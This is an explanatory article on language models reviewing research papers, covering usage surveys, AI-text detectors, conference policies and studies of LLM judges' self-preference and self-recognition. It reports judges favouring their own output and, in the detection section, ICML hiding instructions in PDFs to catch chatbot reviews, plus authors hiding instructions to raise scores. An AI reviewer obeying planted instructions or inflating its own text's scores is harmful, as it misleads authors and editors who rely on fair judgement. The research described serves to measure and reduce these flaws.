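# Can AI reviewers be trusted to judge research? Self-preference and homogenised judgement

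## How language models came to review research

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work before a journal or conference publishes it. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many reviewers have done part of this job with large language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions. A few venues have commissioned reviews directly from a model. An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that reads a paper and produces a review, a score or both. One worry is that an AI reviewer may favour text that resembles its own output. Another is that AI reviewers may judge papers so similarly that a paper with four reviews has had fewer than four independent readings.

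### Reviewers, scores and area chairs

A journal editor either rejects a submission or sends it to two or three specialists and decides based on their reports, usually after the authors have revised the paper. In computer science, conference papers are also finished publications, and large machine-learning conferences receive thousands of submissions for a single deadline. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions in 2026, up from 6,538 in 2023. It had 17,886 reviewers, some of whom were required to review because they had submitted papers.

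*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied that conference and reproduces its review form. Reviewers summarise the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and grade it from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality. They also ask the authors questions, give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision in a written meta-review. More senior chairs settle borderline cases.

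ICML accepted 26.6% of its 2026 submissions. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 27.4% that year, based on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people (ICLR, 2026). Much of the research on AI reviewers uses ICLR data because the conference publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

### How often human reviewers agree

Any claim that an AI reviewer is unreliable needs a comparison with human reviewers, whose own reliability is poor. The best evidence comes from two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first as program chairs in 2014 and re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. The committees disagreed on 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted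 43 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

The 2021 chairs repeated the exercise with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

If both committees had drawn lots at the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers, and each would have rejected 77.3% of the other's choices. They disagreed on 23.0%, which is better than a lottery but not by a wide margin. Some of the disagreement was about papers that could reasonably have gone either way. The rate falls to 16.0% if cases where an area chair had marked the recommendation as open to change are counted as agreement. Borderline papers don't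 explain all of the disagreement, since on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. Agreement was worst on the top papers. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and "spotlights", with three in common.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores themselves. They modelled each score as a sum of three terms:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

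The estimated variances were 1.28 for the judgement reviewers share, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. With leniency removed, about half of the variation in scores, 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), is shared between reviewers, and the rest is particular to one person. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citations, though the scores of rejected papers did. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at spotting weak papers and bad at spotting strong ones.

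They also warned against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers based on how many references they had would agree perfectly and still be wrong. If mistakes are inevitable, varied mistakes may be preferable because they don't exclude the same kind of paper every time. This argument matters much more once many reviewers consult the same few models.

It is hard to tell whether decisions have become noisier since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) fitted a statistical model to public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 and simulated pairs of committees, which disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. One weakness of the estimate is that it treats agreement among a paper's reviewers as evidence of the paper's quality. Reviewers who converge during discussion therefore look accurate, as would reviewers who converge because they used the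 same language model.

### Where a model enters

Language models most commonly enter peer review when an individual reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot and uses the answer, with or without telling anyone. The result may be an AI-generated review, in which the model supplies both the text and the judgement, or an AI-assisted one, in which a person judges the paper and uses a model for part of the work. Many venues allow the mildest form of assistance, polishing, in which the reviewer writes the review and the model improves the English.

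A conference can also supply the model itself. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent at ICLR 2025 commented on reviews people had already written, and that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their text. The reviewers still made the judgement themselves. An official AI review shifts at least part of the judgement to the model, because authors and area chairs receive a complete assessment from it. The AI conference AAAI placed such a review beside the human ones in its 2026 pilot.

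Screening happens before or alongside review and can lead to early rejection. ICLR 2026 used software to catch citations of nonexistent papers by extracting each submission's references and searching for them in bibliographic databases. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated titles into English, so at least three people looked at a flagged paper before the chairs rejected it.

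Area chairs also use models. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the ICML 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues, 75 had used a model for their duties. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked a model to synthesise the reviews. In these cases, models may have helped both to write the reviews and to summarise them.

### How an LLM judge gives a score or a preference

Most AI reviewers are built on a more general technique, the LLM judge, in which a language model scores or compares texts of any kind. To get a score, the user gives the model the text, the criteria and the scale, and asks for a number, often after some written reasoning. To get a preference, the user supplies two texts and asks which is better. Careful experimenters run each comparison in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever text comes first. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers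 can also look at the probability it gave to each possible score or preference, which is a finer measure than the single answer.

A language model needs little input to write a review. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) generated reviews with prompts, the simplest of which gave the model the paper under review and the conference's reviewing guidelines. A longer version added general advice on reviewing. The agents that Baumann and colleagues tested take a PDF and return a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating.

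A score of 7 from a model does not necessarily mean the same as a 7 from a human reviewer. Human reviewers also differ in leniency, but a conference can estimate those differences and correct for them, as NeurIPS did in 2014. A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt, the model version and other settings, so a finding about "AI reviewers" is about particular models under particular instructions.

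### How much reviewing involves a model

In an early study, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models could have written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four conferences held in 2023 and 2024. They compared the reviews with reference texts written by experts and by models. This method estimates the share of such text across a whole collection of reviews, but cannot identify which reviews contain it.

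The best-known figure for AI-generated reviews is for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 15,899 reviews, 21% of the total, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi wrote for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. As a sensible check, the company ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the detector classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

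In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on reviews from ICLR 2027 and earlier years. The 125,850 reviews for 2027 were collected in November 2026, eight days after they became public. Gusev set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about one in a thousand reviews from before 2023.

| ICLR year | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
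| 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |

MELD and GigaCheck agree until 2025 and then diverge. Gusev's tests on texts of known origin suggest why. MELD caught all 5,000 reviews that five models had written from the paper alone, but it also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. GigaCheck flagged only 7.7% of the polished reviews but missed about a third of the generated ones. MELD's figure is therefore closer to a count of reviews that a model wrote or edited, which includes most ICLR 2027 reviews. The share that a model wrote entirely is smaller, but it can't be determined precisely from these data.

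Journals show the same pattern at lower rates. Among sampled reviews from 2024 to 2026, MELD flagged 31.4% at the PLOS journals, 29.3% at F1000 and its sister platforms, and 11.5% at the physics publisher SciPost.

Surveys can show what reviewers used a model for, which detectors cannot. Half of the 1,311 reviewers who answered the ICML 2026 survey had used one. Of these, 73.8% had used it to polish their own text and 66.5% to help them understand the paper. Handing over judgement was rarer. Among reviewers whose assigned rules allowed limited use, 14.8% had asked a model for the paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review. Both uses were against the rules, and the survey excluded people already caught breaking them, so the true shares are probably higher.

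### Why detectors confuse polished with generated text

AI-text detectors come in two main kinds. Some run a text through a language model and measure how predictable the words are, since model-written prose tends to be more predictable than human prose. Others, including Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on large collections of human texts and AI-written counterparts. Both kinds examine only wording, so they can't determine who formed the opinions in a review, which is what a conference most wants to know.

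Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on peer reviews. They took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 and earlier, then had models write new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. The commercial detectors did well on reviews that were entirely human or entirely generated. Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones. The detectors struggled with reviews that combined human and model writing. Pangram labelled 3.1% of polished reviews as "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%, although both also offer the label "Mixed". The rate depended on which model did the polishing. Pangram's ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a Qwen model.

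NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer had used a model to polish their reviews, a 3% error rate would mean about 2,250 false accusations. A complete ban on models would be no easier to enforce with Pangram, which classified 74.7% of the polished reviews as human-written.

Reviews that a model expands from a person's notes cause greater confusion. In the experiment, the notes averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these reviews "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed", although the main points had come from a human reviewer. When asked to polish a review, the model also sometimes added points of its own if the reviewer attached the paper or did not tell it to preserve the content.

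There is decent evidence that a model produced most of the wording in about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews. The main reason for caution about this figure is that an unknown share of these reviews will have rested on a person's own assessment.

ICML 2026 tried a different kind of detection, hiding instructions in the PDFs of papers whose reviewers had agreed not to use a model. A chatbot that followed the instructions would include two random phrases in its review. The chance of even one false alarm across all of the roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference caught 398 reviewers and rejected the 497 papers they had submitted. The method is precise but easy to evade. It flagged roughly 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model.

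### What venues allow

Kim and colleagues sort the 2025 and 2026 rules on using models in peer review into four types. Some venues ban any use, as ICML did in 2025 and the computer-vision conference CVPR did in 2026. Others, including the journals *Nature* and *PNAS*, permit help with language only. NeurIPS 2025 also let reviewers use a model to understand background concepts. ICLR 2026 ruled out few specific uses but required reviewers to disclose any use and take responsibility for everything they submitted. Confidentiality rules also vary. *Nature* lets reviewers enter a manuscript into a secure tool, while the conferences of the computing society ACM forbid sharing it with any model.

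Enforcement is starting to rely on more than a review's wording. ICLR 2026 ran two detectors and told area chairs when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, but left the chairs to judge its quality. For 2027, ICLR has reviewers file an initial, unpolished report that authors never see. Using AI to fill in that report counts as misrepresentation, as does a substantial mismatch between it and the final review, and the conference may reject the offender's own papers for either. The comparison rightly focuses on what the reviewer thought before a model rewrote it, but someone determined to cheat could still paraphrase a chatbot's output by hand.

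### Four parts of trust

Whether AI reviewers deserve trust is too broad a question to test, but it can be split into four narrower questions that experiments can answer.

A review is accurate if the problems it raises are real, it catches the paper's serious problems, and its scores separate weak papers from strong ones. Agreement with human decisions is a weak test of accuracy, because a second human committee would reject half the papers the first one accepted. A better test is whether the review catches errors that researchers have planted in a paper.

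A judge is free from irrelevant preferences if its scores don't change when something unrelated to merit does, such as the author's name or the model that polished the prose. A judge with self-preference fails this test because it tends to rate its own output above other text of equal quality.

A review's independence affects how much it adds to the others. Half of a human reviewer's score is personal opinion, which partly averages out over several reviewers, but mistakes that reviewers tend to make on the same papers (correlated errors) do not average out, however many reviews a conference collects.

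Resistance to manipulation means that authors cannot raise their score by hiding instructions in the file, having a model rewrite the text to suit a reviewer's taste, or making any other change that does not improve the research.

Baumann and colleagues treat diversity of reviews and resistance to gaming as necessary conditions for automation, but say that meeting both would still not be enough. A reviewer can be impartial, independent and hard to game without being accurate. A coin toss meets those three conditions, but it is useless because its result has nothing to do with the paper's quality. A model could also be accurate, impartial and hard to game, but if all four reviewers of a paper consulted it, the area chair could receive four reviews with the same opinion.

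## Measuring self-preference apart from real quality

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answers have to be compared with others that are just as good. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can make a good model look biased, since a model that writes the best answers should pick them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers. However, the eight judges together put Opus first in 69.3% of rankings, so its high rate mostly reflects good answers. A small Qwen model ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competing answers and would look unbiased on this measure. But its answers were the weakest of the eight,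 and it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

### A two-by-two example

Separating bias from quality takes at least two judges and two texts. Suppose models A and B each write a text, and each then scores both.

| | A's text | B's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Judge B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Each score can be split up much as Cortes and Lawrence split the scores of human reviewers:

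score = overall average + leniency of the judge + general quality of the text + this judge's extra for this text

The own-model premium is the last part when the judge and the author are the same model. Subtracting along a row removes leniency, because a judge that adds half a point to everything adds it to both texts. Each row then contains the real quality gap between the texts and one premium:

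judge A: quality gap + A's premium = 0.5

judge B: quality gap − B's premium = 0.0

The quality gap is the same in both rows, so subtracting one row from the other removes it:

A's premium + B's premium = (7.0 − 6.5) − (6.0 − 6.0) = 0.5

The contrast of 0.5 is evidence that at least one of the two judges favours its own text, but it does not show which. If the texts are equally good, the self-preference is judge A's, since it scored its own text higher. But if A's text really is half a point better, judge A scored both accurately and judge B gave its own text half a point too much. Only outside evidence about quality can settle this. Adding more judges helps, although outside judges that favour their own texts still distort the comparison a little.

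Leniency is worth removing from scores because it varies widely between judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that switching the judge model changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average but leniency by 23.2. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models graded one another, and those that received higher grades tended to grade more strictly (r = −0.685). If that pattern is general, raw scores will understate self-preference in strong models and overstate it in weak ones.

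Differences in answer quality can also strongly distort measures of a judge's preference for its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between answers from the same four families. No judge saw its own output, so the experiment measured preference for other models in the judge's family. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased (+16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4). But these differences correlated almost perfectly with the quality of each family's answers (r = 0.95). The researchers then compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own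 family by 7.6 points, Llama by 3.4 and Gemma by 8.4.

### Human scores and checkable answers

Human ratings can supply the missing evidence about quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models. Their regression predicts a judge's score from the judge's leniency, the human score, and whether the judge or a related model wrote the answer. With leniency and the human score accounted for, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower.

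The weak point of this method is the human score. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression counts that difference as self-preference. Noisy human ratings cause a similar problem, because real differences in quality that the raters miss can also be counted as self-preference.

Tasks with checkable answers allow quality to be measured without human ratings. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer in such a pair, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time, so most of its self-preference was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong, it still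 chose that answer 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference and found more of it in stronger models.

The 86% sounds damning, but it needs a baseline. A model that got a problem wrong is badly placed to judge other answers to it, and even a coin toss would pick the model's own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions the judge had answered wrongly and recorded the probability that it voted for its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they swapped in another model's wrong answer and recorded the probability again:

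self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

They applied this test to 37,448 comparisons, reproducing four earlier studies with 16 models. The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those methods had measured, and 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 32.9% to −4.7%, so it was slightly less likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 judges kept a significant bias. Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference fell from 65.4% to a still large 23.3%.

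The 89.6% shows that the old metric mostly measured confusion, since an impartial but confused judge would never have scored zero on it. It doesn't show that judges are nearly unbiased. A possible objection to the new control is that wrong answers differ, and a judge that has calculated 42 will favour 42 whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, and got consistent results with wider margins of error. This imprecision is a limitation for strong models, which make few mistakes to study. Qwen2.5-72B's maths result, for example, comes from only 20 questions.

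### Neutral judges and equal-quality pairs

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold" judgements as a stand-in for true quality and measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers depart from them. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran this method, they took the gold judgements from a majority vote of three other language models. This costs little, but it cannot detect a preference that those three models share with the judge.

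Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used neutral models to find pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 short prompts on a ten-point scale. Two answers to a prompt counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. For a baseline, the researchers designated one answer in pairs written by other models and measured how often the judge picked it.

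Of the 20 models tested as judges, eight had a significant bias towards their own answers, nine had a significant bias towards other models' answers, and three had almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. The average bias across all 20 models was less than +2 points because biases in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

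"Equal quality" describes these pairs only loosely. The two scoring models differed by a median of 0.38 points on the same answer, more than the tolerance for calling two answers equal. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal label 79.8% of the time on a sample of deliberately hard cases.

The baseline also doesn't remove general tastes for length or style, although Yang and colleagues present it as doing so. Their formula counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would have a bias of 100% − 50% = +50 points, even if every other judge shared its taste for length. It would have self-preference in the ordinary sense but no own-model premium.

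Seven of the 20 judges also failed a basic competence check, choosing the better answer in fewer than 80% of clear-cut pairs. Two of them, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, performed close to chance, so their bias figures mean little. The prompt asked for a single letter, which may have suited them badly.

### Objective rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. If self-preference depends on vague criteria, precise ones should remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models and criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a given test. They measured how often a judge marked failed criteria as met, then divided its error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on unrelated models' outputs.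 A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. The effects were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where eight judges had ratios clearly above 1 and GPT-5's reached 20.

That last number needs careful interpretation because GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming criteria correctly, and a ratio of two small error rates can easily become very large. Its failures were also on harder problems. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had an overall ratio of 6.0 but only 1.1 in the hardest group. GPT-5 therefore still shows a substantial bias after grouping by difficulty, but part of it may come from mistakes that have nothing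 to do with whose program it is judging. A model that misreads a problem can write a program based on the misreading, then check the program against the same misreading. It would presumably pass anyone else's program with the same flaw, and grouping by difficulty does not test for that.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more subjective criteria. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five models and corrected for the judge's leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while Llama 4 Maverick was almost exactly neutral.

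### One answer, several judges

Ansari and colleagues held quality fixed by comparing different judges' rankings of the same text. For each answer, they took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the judge that wrote it. A positive result means that the judge ranked its own answer closer to first than the others did. Using ranks also removes differences in leniency, since every judge assigns the same eight places.

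On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did, out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favoured their own answers. Two other measures calculated from the same judgements gave quite different results.

| Judge | Places gained by own answer | Extra points for own answer (0–5 scale) | Share of competitors ranked below own answer |
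|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra appears self-critical when measured by points but strongly self-preferring when measured by ranks. This is probably because Terra grades strictly, so even a low score for its own answer was high compared with the scores it gave others. Rank is the best of the three measures, but it limits how much a highly placed model can gain. The outside judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could gain at most about one place, and it gained 0.97. Its self-preference may therefore be stronger than its position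 in the table suggests.

Physicians have not yet finished a blind review, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of its own text or those of the outside judges were more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol might be detecting real merits that the others miss. Either way, people whose text an AI reviewer will judge benefit from having used the same model as the reviewer.

### Why the studies disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured self-preference depended heavily on the test. It had the strongest bias against its own answers among Yang and colleagues' 20 judges. In the rubric study, it was neutral on instruction-following (a ratio of 0.98) and clearly favoured its own programs (1.78). These results need not conflict, because Yang and colleagues measured the share of stable choices between two good answers, while the rubric study measured a ratio of errors about failed criteria.

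How a study treats unstable verdicts also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of the verdicts in their experiment changed when the two answers swapped places. They counted these verdicts as ties, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference in those pairs.

Question difficulty inflates estimates of self-preference in studies that don't control for it. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will often pick the wrong answer, and on questions the judge itself got wrong, that answer is its own. This explains most of the difference between the estimates from Chen and colleagues and those from Roytburg and colleagues, who both used the same maths, factual and programming benchmarks.

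The choice of comparison models can raise or lower measured self-preference. Pombal and colleagues excluded the judge's relatives from the comparison group, while the outside judges in the medical study included one relative each. If relatives favour each other's text, including them makes self-preference look smaller. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026) shows that the effect of family ties is unpredictable. It found self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of 12 pairings of judge and author, counting relatives. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but marked down those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0. Self-preference also varied by criterion, averaging 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety.

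Some careful studies find little or no self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both human ratings and the views of outside judges, and found no significant preference for a judge's own family in any of three model families. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' prose by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average, led by Kimi K2.6 with a gap of 1.09 on a seven-point scale. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. With controls for quality and leniency, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

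That figure excludes two judges that barely distinguished between the selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. Including them gives a figure of 0.18, which is statistically significant, but not when the analysis allows self-preference to vary by judge. The null result is somewhat fragile, and it averages over judges that differed widely. It is still consistent with the idea that much of self-preference is a response to familiar wording, which these selections did not contain.

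The evidence suggests that many LLM judges, but not all, are biased towards their own output, and that the size of the bias depends on the task. A figure for one judge on one benchmark is a poor guide to other judges, or even to the same judge on other benchmarks. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found gaps from −38% to +90% on one dataset and from −21% to +56% on another.

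### What reduces the bias

The easiest remedy is to have the judge reason before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this substantially reduced harmful self-preference, and that longer reasoning helped more. Other studies have not reliably reproduced this effect. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they applied the control for difficulty, and reasoning seemed to increase the bias of Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning slightly increased bias in some cases, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not help on IFEval.

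Having judges assess each aspect of quality separately looks more promising. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, then took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-preferring judges by 31.5% on average, without much loss in their ability to spot clearly better answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was much smaller.

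Rubrics help in a limited way. In the IFEval experiments, self-preference was much weaker with a rubric than when judges compared two answers directly, but no weaker than when they gave each answer a single score. In the medical study, removing the rubric barely changed the result (1.26 places without it, on a sample of 100 questions, against 1.22 with it).

Hiding the author's identity is a sensible precaution, but it does little about a bias that comes from the text. Ansari and colleagues found that showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. However, judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when Chae and colleagues described it as "your own selection" than when they attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true.

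Using a panel of different models is the best-supported way to reduce self-preference. If one judge in a panel of four adds 0.5 to the scores of its own text and the others are neutral towards that text, the average score rises by only 0.125. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference on IFEval without removing it. In their tests, including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. Dropping criteria on which the judges disagreed also reduced the bias, but this would be risky in peer review, where the disputed criteria may be the important ones.

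Two further methods correct the judge directly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the premium and subtracting it from the score, but this requires knowing which model wrote the text, and a conference rarely knows that about a paper. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adjusted a judge's internal activations as it ran and cut unjustified self-preference by up to 97%. The adjustment was unstable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer, so it could correct some errors but introduce others.

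### From short answers to full papers

Almost all of this evidence comes from short texts. Yang and colleagues used single prompts, including one asking for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Roytburg and colleagues ran their sanity check on maths answers, multiple-choice questions, summaries and translations. The rubric study used instructions, programs and medical chats. The medical study used answers to single questions and consultations of up to eight turns.

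Length could change the result in either direction. In the medical study, self-preference fell by 0.54 places when a model's answer to a single question was twice as long, but rose by 0.24 to 0.33 places when its side of a consultation was twice as long. Each text in these experiments came from one model, whereas a research paper may combine human research with prose that one or more models have polished. Self-preference could be weaker for such a paper, but these studies don't let us estimate it.

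The equal-quality, rubric and medical studies also compare models only with one another, so they do not test for a preference for AI text, which is a judge's tendency to rate any model's writing above human writing of equal quality. If every judge on a panel had that preference to the same degree, it would cancel out of the two-by-two contrast just as real quality does. A panel could therefore have no own-model premium and still put every human author at a disadvantage.

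## Why a model may favour text that resembles its own

Prompts rarely identify a text's author to an LLM judge, so a bias towards its own output normally has to come from the text itself. The judge might recognise its own writing, reward text it finds predictable, or share other models' preference for AI-written text. When a prompt does name an author, the name can change the score even if it is false. A bias towards only the judge's own text would disadvantage authors who use a different model, while a bias towards AI text in general would disadvantage authors who write without AI.

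### Self-recognition

One explanation is that a judge model recognises its own text from traces in the writing and scores it higher for that reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this idea on news summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B, all now old models. They showed each model two summaries of the same article, one its own, and asked in separate prompts which it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models.

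The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate. Versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was close to linear. It held when the researchers trained a model on one collection of articles and tested it on another.

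The training may simply have taught the models to answer with the number of their own summary, though, since that was the right answer in every training pair. If they kept doing so when the question changed to quality, the result would be weak evidence about models without this training. Panickssery and colleagues also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, but authorship didn't determine the right answer in those tasks, so these versions don't rule this out. The researchers describe their own evidence as short of proof, and they had no human ratings to control for the quality of the summaries.

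Another possibility is that models claim whichever text they like best as their own, so that preference produces apparent recognition. Davidson and colleagues used a different set of prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, their models chose the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it. Panickssery and colleagues checked that fine-tuning had not improved the summaries, but a model asked which text is its own may still pick the one it thinks is better.

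Newer models did badly on a harder test. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write short texts and then guess which of the ten had written each one. About 10% of the guesses were correct, which is no better than chance. For the 500-word texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with these two families. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on 100-word texts and 72.3% on 500-word texts. Answering "no" every time would have scored 90%.

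Reluctance may explain some of this failure. GPT-5 almost never claimed authorship, and in one case reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". A model can also process its own text differently without being able to identify it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely models spread their probabilities over the next word while reading various texts. Llama 3.1 70B made more confident predictions when reading its own responses than when reading those of four other models. This held even when the responses appeared as a user's message, where a paper under review would normally go. The difference was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero in those with about 2 billion. Models relied on a different internal mechanism when they had to say whether someone else had written part of their response.

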